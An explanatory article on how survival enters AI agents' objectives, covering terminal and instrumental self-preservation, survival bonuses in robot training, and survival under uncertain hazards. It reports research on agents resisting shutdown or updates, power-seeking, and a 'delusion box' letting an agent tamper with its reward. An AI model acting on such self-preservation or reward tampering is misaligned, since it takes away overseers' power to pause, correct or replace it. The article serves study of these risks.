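# Survival in an AI system's objective, and whether the objective should account for uncertainty

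## What a survival objective is and where uncertainty can enter it

An artificial agent's objective is the quantity that its choices should maximise. In a survival objective, that quantity is the agent's own continued operation. The agent may be a robot in a field or a program working through tasks on a server. Few designers want an agent that only keeps itself running, so they more often add a survival term, which rewards continued operation as part of a larger objective, or leave survival out. Even without a survival term, the agent has a reason to keep running, because it earns nothing more once it stops.

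In all of these cases, someone has to estimate how likely the agent is to survive, and the estimates are often poor. A designer can leave the estimates to the agent, which revises them as it operates, or change the objective so that it penalises bad luck or ignorance. This choice can change where the same robot goes in the same situation.

### From the homeostat to AI agents

The first self-maintaining machines had no objective in this sense. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) defined survival as keeping an animal's "essential variables" within limits. In his example, a man can have his hair cut from four inches to one without consequence, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby had finished the homeostat, a machine built on this principle, in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on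 top, and the current from each unit pushed on the magnets of the others. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, a switch moved that unit to another of its 25 electrical settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching continued through the 390,625 possible combinations until the magnets settled. The machine did not represent probabilities and dealt with an unknown disturbance by trying settings until one worked, which is reasonable when a failed trial does no harm.

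The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reconstructs how they were supposed to feed. Their hutch contained a charger and a 20-watt lamp. A tortoise with a full battery steered away from so bright a light; as the battery ran down its amplifiers weakened, the lamp no longer repelled it, and it drove inside. Holland found no record of the full cycle ever succeeding, and Walter himself expected most of his creatures to "perish by the wayside" if left alone. (The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire. The replacement had a lamp but no charger.)

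Survival later entered objectives through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the largest total reward. The reward is a number, and in artificial systems an engineer usually writes the rule that sets it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts that practice with theories in which reward comes from an organism's need to keep its essential variables within bounds. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows such a theory and defines reward as a reduction in the distance from a bodily optimum. Some earlier work had gone further. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objected that almost all previous work on survival used hand-made rewards, which did not guarantee survival behaviour, and started instead from the probability of staying alive. Kelkar (2021), in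 *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, raised self-preservation as a "meta objective" that capable agents might turn out to need. In AI agents with memory, tools and long tasks, self-preservation is a safety concern. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, asks how to tell whether such an agent holds its own persistence as a goal or only uses it as a means.

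### An objective for a field robot

Consider a robot that collects soil samples in a river delta. Each morning it can go to the ridge, go to the marsh or stay in its shed. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the three simplest policies here make the same choice every day. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each sample. Its hazard is the probability that something destroys or stops it in a given step (here a day) if it has lasted until then.

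Because the robot's results depend partly on luck, the designer compares policies by expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a sample tomorrow counts 0.95 times as much as a sample today, and one the day after counts 0.95² times as much.

Suppose the robot transmits each day's results before it faces that day's danger, so that even its last day counts. With a constant hazard h, and counting today as day 0, the robot is still operating on day t with probability (1 − h)^t. Adding up the discounted days gives 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). For the ridge, with a hazard of 1 per cent, that is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or 16.8.

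| Policy | Samples per day | Hazard per day | Expected days in operation | Expected discounted days | Expected discounted samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shed | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Ridge | 2 | 1% | 100 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Marsh | 4 | 10% | 10 | 6.9 | 27.6 |

### Survival as the whole objective, as a side effect and as a term

Altman writes the two pure cases as a pair of formulas. In the first, the agent chooses its policy π to maximise the expected discounted sum of "alive" flags:

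$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

The flag **1**[alive_t] equals 1 if the agent is in operation at step t and 0 if it is not. In the second, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards r_t:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

The first formula is a survival objective. An agent that follows it shows terminal self-preservation, meaning that it seeks to survive because the objective counts survival itself. The fifth column of the table gives each policy's score under this objective. The shed policy scores highest, so the robot never collects a sample. Yoshida uses the same kind of flag in a stricter objective, the probability that the flag stays at 1 at every step up to a chosen horizon, and then derives a reward from it. Unlike a sum of flags, which gives credit for each day in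 operation, this probability counts only histories in which the agent survives to the horizon.

The second formula has no term for survival, but survival still affects the choice. The marsh yields twice as many samples a day as the ridge, so a robot whose objective covered a single day would go there. Over the longer run the ridge scores higher, 33.6 to 27.6, because a robot lost in the marsh collects nothing afterwards. Choosing the ridge for this reason is instrumental self-preservation, which means seeking to survive because survival helps to achieve something else. Altman traces the general argument to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that continued operation helps to achieve almost any final goal, and to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to seek power under mild conditions.

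The strength of the instrumental reason to survive depends on future rewards. If the robot instead lost one point each day until someone ended the job, and nothing afterwards, being switched off early would improve its total, so it would have a reason to stop, other things being equal.

On the ridge, the two motives lead to much the same behaviour. Both kinds of robot would avoid a flooded path if the detour were short. They would differ if offered a one-way trip to the river mouth that yields 40 samples at once and destroys the robot. A robot that maximises samples goes, because 40 exceeds 33.6. A robot that maximises its days in operation refuses, however many samples the trip yields. Choices that separate the motives this clearly are rare outside constructed examples. Altman argues that behaviour alone cannot reliably distinguish the two motives, so he looks for a test in a model of the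 agent's recorded trajectories.

Between the pure cases lies the objective with a survival term:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(r_t+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right)\right]$$

The weight λ sets how many samples one day of operation is worth in itself. At λ = 1 the ridge scores 50.4, the marsh 34.5 and the shed 19.6, so the robot keeps working, but it now has a terminal reason for caution as well as an instrumental one. Once λ rises above about 12, the shed scores higher than the ridge and the robot stops working. A designer who adds a survival term therefore sets the value of the robot's existence relative to its mission, even if nobody discussed the number.

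The word "survival" can also be used too broadly. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009) uses "survival variables" for quantities a system must keep within a given range, such as a robot's battery charge, and treats them as one part of a wider motivational structure. That usage is close to Ashby's. But the paper also counts a chess program's chance of winning as its one survival variable, even though a program that loses is still running and can play again. If success at any task counts as survival, every objective becomes a survival objective and the contrast between the two formulas disappears. It is safer to reserve the term for the agent's own continued operation.

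### Risk, ambiguity and doubt about the goal

Both formulas already contain uncertainty. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over outcomes, and the designer needs probabilities to calculate it. In the table, the marsh's 10 per cent hazard is a known number, as it might be after hundreds of robots had worked there. The designer knows the odds but can't be sure whether this robot will return tonight. Uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are known is called risk.

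Now suppose that no robot has ever entered the marsh. One geologist puts the daily hazard at 2 per cent, another at 18 per cent, and the designer has no reason to trust either more. This uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity. Experience can reduce it, since a few dozen robot-days in the marsh would show which estimate was closer. That experience would not reduce the remaining risk, because even if the designer knew the hazard exactly, the robot might not return tonight.

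A designer can give each geologist a probability of one half and calculate an ordinary expected value. The chance of losing the robot on the first day is then 10 per cent, as before. This is a reasonable objection to treating ambiguity separately, but two questions remain: where the one half came from, and whether a decision that could lose the robot should rest on it.

The robot can also be uncertain about its goal. It may know every hazard in the delta and still not know whether its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, would give up the robot for a better set of samples. Evidence about this has to come from the principal, through instructions, corrections or a signal to come home, rather than from a survey of the marsh.

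### Four places to put uncertainty

**The agent's beliefs.** The designer can leave the objective unchanged and give the agent a probability for each possible hazard. If the marsh's hazard is equally likely to be 2 or 18 per cent, the robot can expect 58.0 discounted samples there in the first case and 18.1 in the second, an average of 38.0. This is more than the ridge's 33.6, so the robot goes to the marsh. If it averaged the hazards first, it would use 10 per cent, expect 27.6 samples and choose the ridge. The results differ because the robot would last much longer at 2 per cent, so most of the expected samples come from that case. The robot can also update its probabilities, since each safe return is some evidence for the lower hazard.

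A designer can account for uncertainty through the shape of the objective, which sets how much a given total is worth. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each further unit is worth less to it. Suppose one plan yields 100 samples for certain and another has equal chances of yielding 250 or none. The gamble has the higher average, 125, but if the objective counts the square root of the total, the sure plan scores 10 and the gamble averages about 7.9. A survival term instead assigns value directly to the robot's operation, and would do so even if every outcome were certain.

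A **worst-case objective**, also called a robust objective, scores each policy by its result under the least favourable of a set of plausible probabilities. If the designer accepts both geologists' figures as plausible, the marsh scores 18.1, the ridge still scores 33.6, and the robot goes to the ridge. The designer doesn't have to estimate how likely each geologist is to be right, but does have to decide which figures to include. A third geologist's figure of 40 per cent, if included, would lower the marsh's score again, however weak the evidence for it.

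**The agent's belief about what its goal is.** The designer can also make the agent uncertain about its objective. Suppose the robot starts with a 30 per cent probability that its principal wants it kept out of the marsh, and a 70 per cent probability that the principal wants samples above all. If a principal of the first kind would send a recall signal with probability 80 per cent, and one of the second kind with probability 10 per cent, then receiving the signal raises the robot's probability for the first from 30 to about 77 per cent. The robot treats the signal as evidence about its goal, whereas a robot certain of its goal would treat it only as an interruption to its sampling. Altman cites an analysis by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues of a robot that can disable its own off switch, which concluded that such a machine needs uncertainty about its objective if people are to interrupt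 it safely. The designer must still specify how the principal's signals relate to the principal's wishes, and the 80 and 10 per cent in this example are guesses too.

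## Defining survival and turning it into a reward

To reward survival, a designer must first write a rule that sets the agent's "alive" flag to 1 or 0. The sampling robot is clearly out of operation if it is at the bottom of the river, but it is harder to classify if it still runs but has a different program, or if its program is intact but its battery is flat. The rule might check the agent's code, its physical condition, or only whether the current training run has ended. Each rule gives the agent something different to protect, and some of the resulting behaviour has little to do with staying in operation.

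### Unchanged code

On a strict rule, the agent survives as long as its program stays the same. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this rule to an idealised agent based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. (No computer could run AIXI. Theorists use it to ask what an ideal learner would do.) They placed the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and defined the survival agent's utility at step t as

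$$u_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t=c_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where c_0 is the original code and c_t is the code at step t. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total of u over a fixed number of future steps.

In this model, learning does not count as a change of code, because the agent's experience is an input to the code rather than a part of it. A neural network lacks this clean division, because training changes its weights. If the weights count as code, every training step counts as a death. If they don't, someone could retrain the network to do something entirely different and the flag would stay at 1.

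Ring and Orseau argue that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose it has two actions and assigns some probability to an environment where action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes its code for one step, then restores it. In that environment, each use of action 0 would lose the agent one unit of utility and gain it nothing. Once that probability is high enough, the agent never chooses action 0 again, so it gets no further evidence about what action 0 does. If action 0 later became harmless, or became the best way to protect the code, the agent would still avoid it. Ring and Orseau do allow that the agent gains from exploring where it expects to be safe.

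Their other argument concerns an agent that maximises reward and has no survival objective. It has access to a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its inputs, including the reward signal, before they reach it. The highest possible reward is 1, so the agent sets the signal to 1 and leaves it there. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts doing this at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds for r̄ = 0.5. From then on, it can lose reward only if something replaces its code with a program that sets the box differently.

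Ring and Orseau need two special conditions to turn this into an equivalence. First, the code can only ever be the original or one particular "simpleton", which repeats the same action forever and sets the reward to 0. Second, the observation must have room for both the true and false rewards, so that the agent can falsify its reward without losing information. Reward then equals 1 exactly when the code is unchanged. This is the survival agent's utility function, so the two agents have the same optimal policies. Ring and Orseau show this only for an agent that already knows its environment, but they consider it reasonable to expect the same of a learning agent in the limit.

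The argument depends on the condition about the simpleton. If the replacement program also set the box to 1, the reward would continue after the original code was gone, and the agent would have no reason to prefer its own code to the replacement. So the argument supports the narrower conclusion that an agent controlling its own reward may have nothing left to protect except that control.

### Staying within bodily limits

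Yoshida, like Ashby, defined survival by the agent's physical condition. The agent is alive while variables such as its energy level stay inside a "viability zone". To avoid a hard boundary, he assigned each state s_t a probability that the agent will be alive at the next step, written P(A_{t+1} = 1 | s_t), where A is 1 if the agent is alive. A robot with a low battery is then considered alive but in danger.

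Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas the probability of surviving every step, which Yoshida wants to maximise, is a product, and taking logarithms closes part of that gap. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning one complete sequence of states, observations and actions over T steps. Given the trajectory, the probability of surviving throughout is the product of the step probabilities. The policy's overall survival probability is the average of these products:

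$$P(\text{alive throughout}\mid\pi)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s_t)$$

Write S for "alive throughout", and let Q be any probability distribution over trajectories. The logarithm of the left-hand side then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log P(S\mid\pi)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\left[\log P(S\mid\tau)-\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid\pi)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\tau)\,\|\,P(\tau\mid S,\pi)\big)$$

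The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q lies from the distribution of trajectories among survivors. It is never negative, so without it the right-hand side is a lower bound. Yoshida's algorithm alternates between improving Q and replacing the policy with the one that generates Q. After each replacement Q(τ) equals P(τ | π), so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. What remains is

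$$\log P(S\mid\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P(A_{t+1}=1\mid s_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective whose reward at each step is log P(alive at the next step).

The bound is exact on the ridge, where the hazard is always 1 per cent. Ten days of reward add up to 10 × log 0.99, or −0.1005, which corresponds to the true survival probability of 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent. The bound is loose when some trajectories are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a robot has a 40 per cent chance of surviving a hill route in any weather, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving a river route in dry weather but only 10 per cent in wet. If wet and dry weather are equally likely, the river route is better, with a 50 per cent chance of survival overall. But its average log probability is −1.20, against −0.92 for the hill, so a robot that maximises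 the bound takes the hill. It will be averse to variation in survival probability in the same way when that variation comes from uncertainty about the hazard.

Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of 3 by 3 squares. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or eat. Its battery E ran from 0 to 100 and lost 1 point a step. One object in the grid was food, which restored 5 points, and another was poison, which halved the chance of surviving the next step. The agent did not know at the start which was which. Without poison, the chance of surviving a step was

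$$f(E)=\exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

so the reward was −(E − 60)²/1000, with a further 0.69 subtracted after poison. Eating never brought a positive reward. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard method that updates a table of estimated action values, using a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 1 per cent rate of random actions. After every 1,000 episodes Yoshida froze the table and ran 1,000 test episodes. An agent that acted at random could not last longer than 25 steps. The learning agent's median lifetime grew over training, its battery stayed around 60, and the median number of poison objects it ate was zero throughout.

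That is decent evidence that the reward can produce survival behaviour in a very small world. But the designer still has much of the original work to do, because someone has to supply f. Yoshida assumes that the agent knows the survival probability and suggests that evolution might provide it. In his grid, f gives a fully charged agent only a 20 per cent chance of surviving the next step, which would be odd for a field robot.

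Log probabilities are also never positive, and the derivation adds them up over all T steps regardless of when the agent dies. A learning program that stops counting at death therefore lets the agent avoid further losses by dying. At a battery level of 10, the reward is -2.5 per step, so an early death can score better than a slow recovery. Yoshida ended each training episode at death, but his agent still learned to survive, perhaps because every episode began at a battery level of 60, where the reward is 0.

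### A fixed bonus for each step

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out the general form of this problem, defining death for AIXI-like agents in two ways: the agent receives no further input, or it enters a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. They proved that any policy has the same value under both definitions. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will avoid an action that is certain to kill it. If the designer subtracts a constant so that every reward is negative, the same agent will take that action. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here the agent stops receiving the constant when it dies, so the constant acts as a survival term whether or not the designer intended one.

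The zero reward after death comes from one interpretation of the mathematics. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next input can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues treat the shortfall as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it could equally express ignorance about what comes next. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a perilous one has a 1 in 2 chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives 2. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending means death, always choosing the perilous action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1. If the agent is instead ignorant and assumes the lowest reward in this environment, which is 1, for every step it cannot predict, always choosing the perilous action is worth 4/3 and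 becomes the better policy. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst future is then worth the same as death.

Engineers who train simulated robots to walk usually add the constant on purpose. The humanoid reward in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) is

$$r=v_{\text{fwd}}-0.1\|a\|^2-5\cdot10^{-7}\|F_{\text{impact}}\|^2+C_{\text{alive}}$$

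where v_fwd is forward speed, a is the motor action and F_impact is the force of contact. The alive bonus C_alive is 5 for every step in which the centre of the body is between 1 and 2 units high, and 0 otherwise.

A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore collects almost 5,000. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that its method, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters, kept finding policies that did this. The bonus discouraged policies that fall early, which a learner has to pass through to discover walking. Subtracting the bonus during training solved the problem. *ClipUp* (2020) and *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) report the same problem and solution.

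Removing the bonus can make learning worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure, using a learning algorithm called TD3, and left the bonus out when scoring the trained policies. A bonus of 1 did far better than the others. With 0 the agent fell forward and rarely found a basic gait, and with 5 it balanced but never took a step. The comparison used only TD3 and simple benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about the right size of bonus elsewhere.

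Standing still can be a failure of learning or a correct response to the objective. A humanoid that walks at a speed of 1 without falling earns about 6,000 in 1,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for standing, so one that stands still may simply have got stuck during learning. But if walking carries a risk of falling above roughly 4 in 10,000 per step, its expected total drops below 5,000. Standing still is then the better policy, and a better learning algorithm would not help.

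In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that a common reward formula in adversarial imitation learning contains an unintended survival bonus. In this method, a program called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. The formula is −log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to an action being the expert's. This reward is never negative, and the reward after an episode ends is 0, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode.

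In their example, the expert goes from a start to a middle to a goal. A looping agent goes from start to middle, back to start, to middle again and then to the goal. Both spend half their steps going from start to middle, so D is 1/2 there. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 for that step. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so it earns nothing. With base-10 logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path scores 0.77 and the loop scores 1.06, so the objective itself favours delay.

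Kostrikov and colleagues also replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so that the agent received the same positive reward for everything it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration. But with the always-positive reward, a robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible failed completely to imitate the expert, even with 600 human demonstrations. The alternative formula, log D, is never positive and has the opposite bias, towards ending the episode early.

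Their remedy was to have the discriminator also assign a reward to the state after the ending. If the expert finishes and the agent lingers, the discriminator classifies the finished state as expert-like and rewards it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that even a perfect discriminator can reward looping if each expert action earns a positive reward, and proposes rewards that are neither always positive nor always negative. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a drawback of the remedy by Kostrikov and colleagues, which turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code around the environment.

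Robot designers have kept the survival bonus. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) uses one to stop the policy from learning to end episodes early at the start of training, when most of the robot's actions are penalised. *HuMBLE* (2026) grants one at every step for the same reason and to keep the total reward positive. Others have changed the rest of the reward. The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) avoided termination so strongly that it never crossed difficult terrain until its designers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. They also made a tilt of more than 63 degrees end the episode with a probability of 1 per cent per step, which gives the robot about 100 steps on average to recover. *LEAP* (2026) rewards a four-legged robot for net progress towards its goal and subtracts 2.5 for a fall and 0.002 for each step. Before discounting, one fall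 therefore lowers the reward as much as 1,250 steps of delay, and standing still earns nothing.

In all these designs, "alive" means that the training episode has not ended, and the designer decides what ends it. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) treats early endings as a way to speed up learning and finds that they improved training in three tasks. In one of these tasks, the episode ends when an object falls out of a robot hand. A bonus for each step before the drop would still be called a survival bonus, even though the drop doesn't damage the hand.

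### Set points and entropy

A set-point or homeostatic reward pays the agent for correcting its own condition. In the framework that *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* reviews, due to Keramati and Gutkin, the reward for a single variable x with set point x* is

$$r_t=|x_t-x^*|-|x_{t+1}-x^*|$$

If the robot's set point is a 60 per cent charge, draining the battery to 50 per cent gives a reward of −10 and recharging it to 60 gives +10. The robot therefore gains nothing by draining its battery in order to recharge it, whereas it could gain if every visit to the charger gave a fixed reward. With discounting, the total is slightly negative because the negative reward comes first.

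This formula also penalises a battery at 100, so a robot that follows it would waste charge to get back to 60. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives the example of a sated agent, which has no need to return to the threshold of hunger. Its alternative penalises only the deficit. Neither version accounts for a robot that the river sweeps away at 60 per cent charge. If the recorded distance stops changing, the robot's reward is 0, the same as for one in perfect condition, so the designer has to add a variable for damage.

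*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds vulnerability, meaning that an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. A low battery is then worse for a robot than its distance from the set point suggests, because the robot may no longer be able to reach the charger. This gives the agent a reason to act early, which comes from how its body works rather than from the reward.

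Some researchers have tried to do without set points. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states. They measure variety by entropy, which for n equally likely options equals the natural logarithm of n. The value of a state s is

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

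where H(A | s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, H(S′ | s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state, and α and β are weights. With α = 1 and β = 0, a robot choosing evenly among four actions earns 1.39 a step. A dead robot has no choice of action and earns 0 forever, so the agent avoids death without any survival term. It would also avoid being locked in a safe shed with one possible action, which earns 0 as well. The objective rewards having options, and survival matters only as a condition for them.

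In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) objects that the zero is an assumption. Physically, death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and the parts can end up in far more arrangements than before. He argues that death "ought to be attractive" to these agents unless they start with a distinction between themselves and their environment. Suppose β = 1 and the wreckage of the robot moves each day to one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements. That would earn 6.9 a day, compared with 1.39 for choosing among four actions.

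Kiefer notes that the original experiments used β = 0 by default, so only the entropy of actions counted. This removes the reward for scattered wreckage, but it doesn't answer his objection, because someone has already decided which events are the agent's actions. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) again describes life-preserving behaviour as the avoidance of terminal states that yield no more entropy. That works in a simulation, where the programmer decides what a terminal state yields, but it means the objective depends on a definition of survival that it doesn't supply. Kiefer prefers active inference, in which an agent acts to keep its observations close to what its own model predicts. That model contains set points, which give the agent a reason to keep itself intact, but the designer again has to choose them.

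### Copies, pauses and successors

Suppose the principal copies the sampling robot's program to a second robot, switches the first one off overnight, and installs new navigation software in the morning. Whether the first robot has survived depends on which of the definitions is used.

| Definition | Exact copy elsewhere | Pause | Changed successor in the same body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | Counts only if the rule checks other locations | No loss while the code stays in place | Dead |
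| Within bodily limits at every step | Has its own flag | No loss if the body stays within limits | Alive |
| Bonus per step | Earns its own bonus | Loses the bonus if the clock keeps running | Alive if the episode continues |
| Set point | Has its own variables | No loss if the variables hold steady | Alive |
| Entropy of actions | Adds value only if its actions count as the agent's | Loses value for each step without a choice | Worth more if it has more options |

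Small programming decisions can greatly change how a pause is penalized. Ring and Orseau's agent loses one unit of reward for each step in which its code is missing, and starts earning again when the code returns. Yoshida's objective requires every survival flag to equal 1, so a single 0 is total failure. If the designer sets the flag to 0 during an overnight pause, no later recovery counts, and the log reward for the pause has no lower limit.

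When the reward includes a bonus per step, it matters whether the learning program treats an interruption as an ending. Many simulations stop after 1,000 steps only to start afresh. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant gains from treating these stops as interruptions, so that the agent's estimate of future reward continues past them. With a bonus of 1 a day, a discount factor of 0.95 and no hazard, the last day before an interruption is worth 1 + 0.95 × 20, or 20, but it is worth only 1 if the program records the interruption as an ending. A designer who logs every overnight pause as an ending teaches the robot that a pause is as bad as destruction, which is one way to train resistance to shutdown.

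Suppose the agent counts as alive while any copy is running. If two copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is 1 per cent. The agent then has a reason to make copies and less reason to protect any one of them. Under the entropy objective, two independent robots with four actions each are worth 2.77 per step, compared with 1.39 for one robot, if the designer counts them as one agent.

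The definitions of survival differ most in how they treat successors. If survival means unchanged code, the robot doesn't survive the installation of new navigation software, even if the update only fixes a single error, whereas a robot that only needs a healthy body survives even if the new program belongs to a thief. A designer who wants the robot to accept updates from its principal and guard against tampering needs a rule about who may change its software, and none of these rewards includes one.

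## Calculating survival when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Yoshida's log reward requires the probability of surviving each step, and a designer usually has only estimates of it. Suppose the principal can send the sampling robot to one of two sites for a long stay. Hundreds of robots have worked at site A, and the hazard estimated from their records is 1 per cent a day. No robot has worked at site B. Its hazard is 0 if the mudbank there is stable and 2 per cent a day if it isn't, and the designer considers the two equally likely. Either way, the hazard stays the same throughout the stay.

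For a single day, the ambiguity about B makes no difference. If the possible hazards are h_i and their probabilities are p_i, the chance of surviving one step is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-h_i)=1-\sum_i p_i h_i$$

Only the average hazard appears on the right-hand side. For B that average is 1 per cent, so the robot's chance of surviving the day is 0.99 at either site. It would still be 0.99 if B had a 1 in 100 chance of killing the robot on arrival and were otherwise harmless. An agent that maximises its expected survival over one step therefore needs only the average of the estimate.

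### A hundred days at each site

Over 100 days the two sites come apart:

$$\text{A: } 0.99^{100}\approx 0.366 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12\,(1)^{100}+\tfrac12\,(0.98)^{100}\approx 0.566$$

The effect begins on the second day, when A's survival probability is 0.9801 and B's is 0.9802. The difference of 0.0001 is the variance of B's hazard, because the average of (1 − h)² equals the square of the average plus the variance. It grows with the length of the stay. Over 100 days, lowering the hazard from 1 per cent to 0 raises the chance of survival from 0.366 to 1, while raising the hazard to 2 per cent lowers it only to 0.133. The robot stands to gain much more from the good case than it stands to lose from the bad one. (A worst-case objective would look only at the 0.133 and choose A.)

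B would be the better site for 100 days even if its mudbank were probably unstable, as long as the probability of a stable bank were above about 27 per cent. At that probability the two sites are equally good for 100 days, but B's average hazard is nearly 1.5 per cent a day, so a robot staying only one day should go to A. A robot staying longer than 100 days should go to B. B's advantage also depends on how far apart its possible hazards are. If they were 0.5 and 1.5 per cent a day, the chance of surviving 100 days at B would be 0.413, only slightly better than at A.

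All of this depends on the hazard being the same every day. If the mud shifted each night, so that each day's hazard was drawn independently between 0 and 2 per cent, the robot would face an average hazard of 1 per cent each day regardless of what had happened before. Its chance of lasting 100 days would be 0.366, the same as at A. A designer who writes "1 per cent, plus or minus 1" in a specification leaves out what matters most here, whether the error persists from day to day.

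The preference for B also depends on there being only one robot. Suppose the principal sends ten, and each survives or fails independently of the others once the hazard is fixed. B still has the higher expected number of survivors after 100 days, 5.7 compared with 3.7 at A. But the chance that at least one robot survives is 0.99 at A and 0.88 at B, because an unstable bank endangers all ten. A principal who counts the agent as alive while any copy is running should therefore choose A.

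### Where to take the logarithm

A robot with a log reward might score site B in any of three ways, depending on where the designer averages over the two hazards.

| How the designer scores B | B's score over 100 days | A's score | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Take the log for each hazard, then average the two | −1.010 | −1.005 | A |
| Average the hazards once, then take the log each day | −1.005 | −1.005 | Indifferent |
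| Revise the average after each day survived, then take the log | −0.569 | −1.005 | B |

B's average log is half of 0 plus half of 100 × log 0.98. The logarithm falls more steeply as the survival probability approaches 0, so the bad case weighs more than the good case and the robot prefers A. The two scores are close, but choosing A lowers the robot's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. This scoring departs from expected survival even for a single day, where B scores −0.01010 and A scores −0.01005. The penalty also has no limit. If the designer allowed a one-in-a-million chance that B is certain death, B's average log would be minus infinity and the robot would refuse B whatever benefits it offered. Somebody might want a robot to be this wary of ambiguity, but they should choose this scoring deliberately, since it no longer estimates whether the robot will survive.

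Averaging the hazards once and using 1 per cent every day would give the right score if the mudbank shifted each night, but it gives the wrong score here because this mudbank does not.

Revising the estimate gives the correct answer because the probability of surviving 100 days is the probability of surviving the first day, times the probability of surviving the second given that the robot survived the first, and so on. Each factor must be calculated from what the robot would believe after surviving all the previous days. The product of the 100 factors is 0.566, and its logarithm is −0.569.

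The difference between −1.010 and −0.569 comes from the term missing from Yoshida's lower bound, a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this example, it measures how far the starting beliefs, 50 to 50, are from the beliefs of a robot that has survived all 100 days, 88 to 12 in favour of a stable bank. The divergence is 0.44, which equals the difference. The more the robot would learn from surviving, the looser the bound is here.

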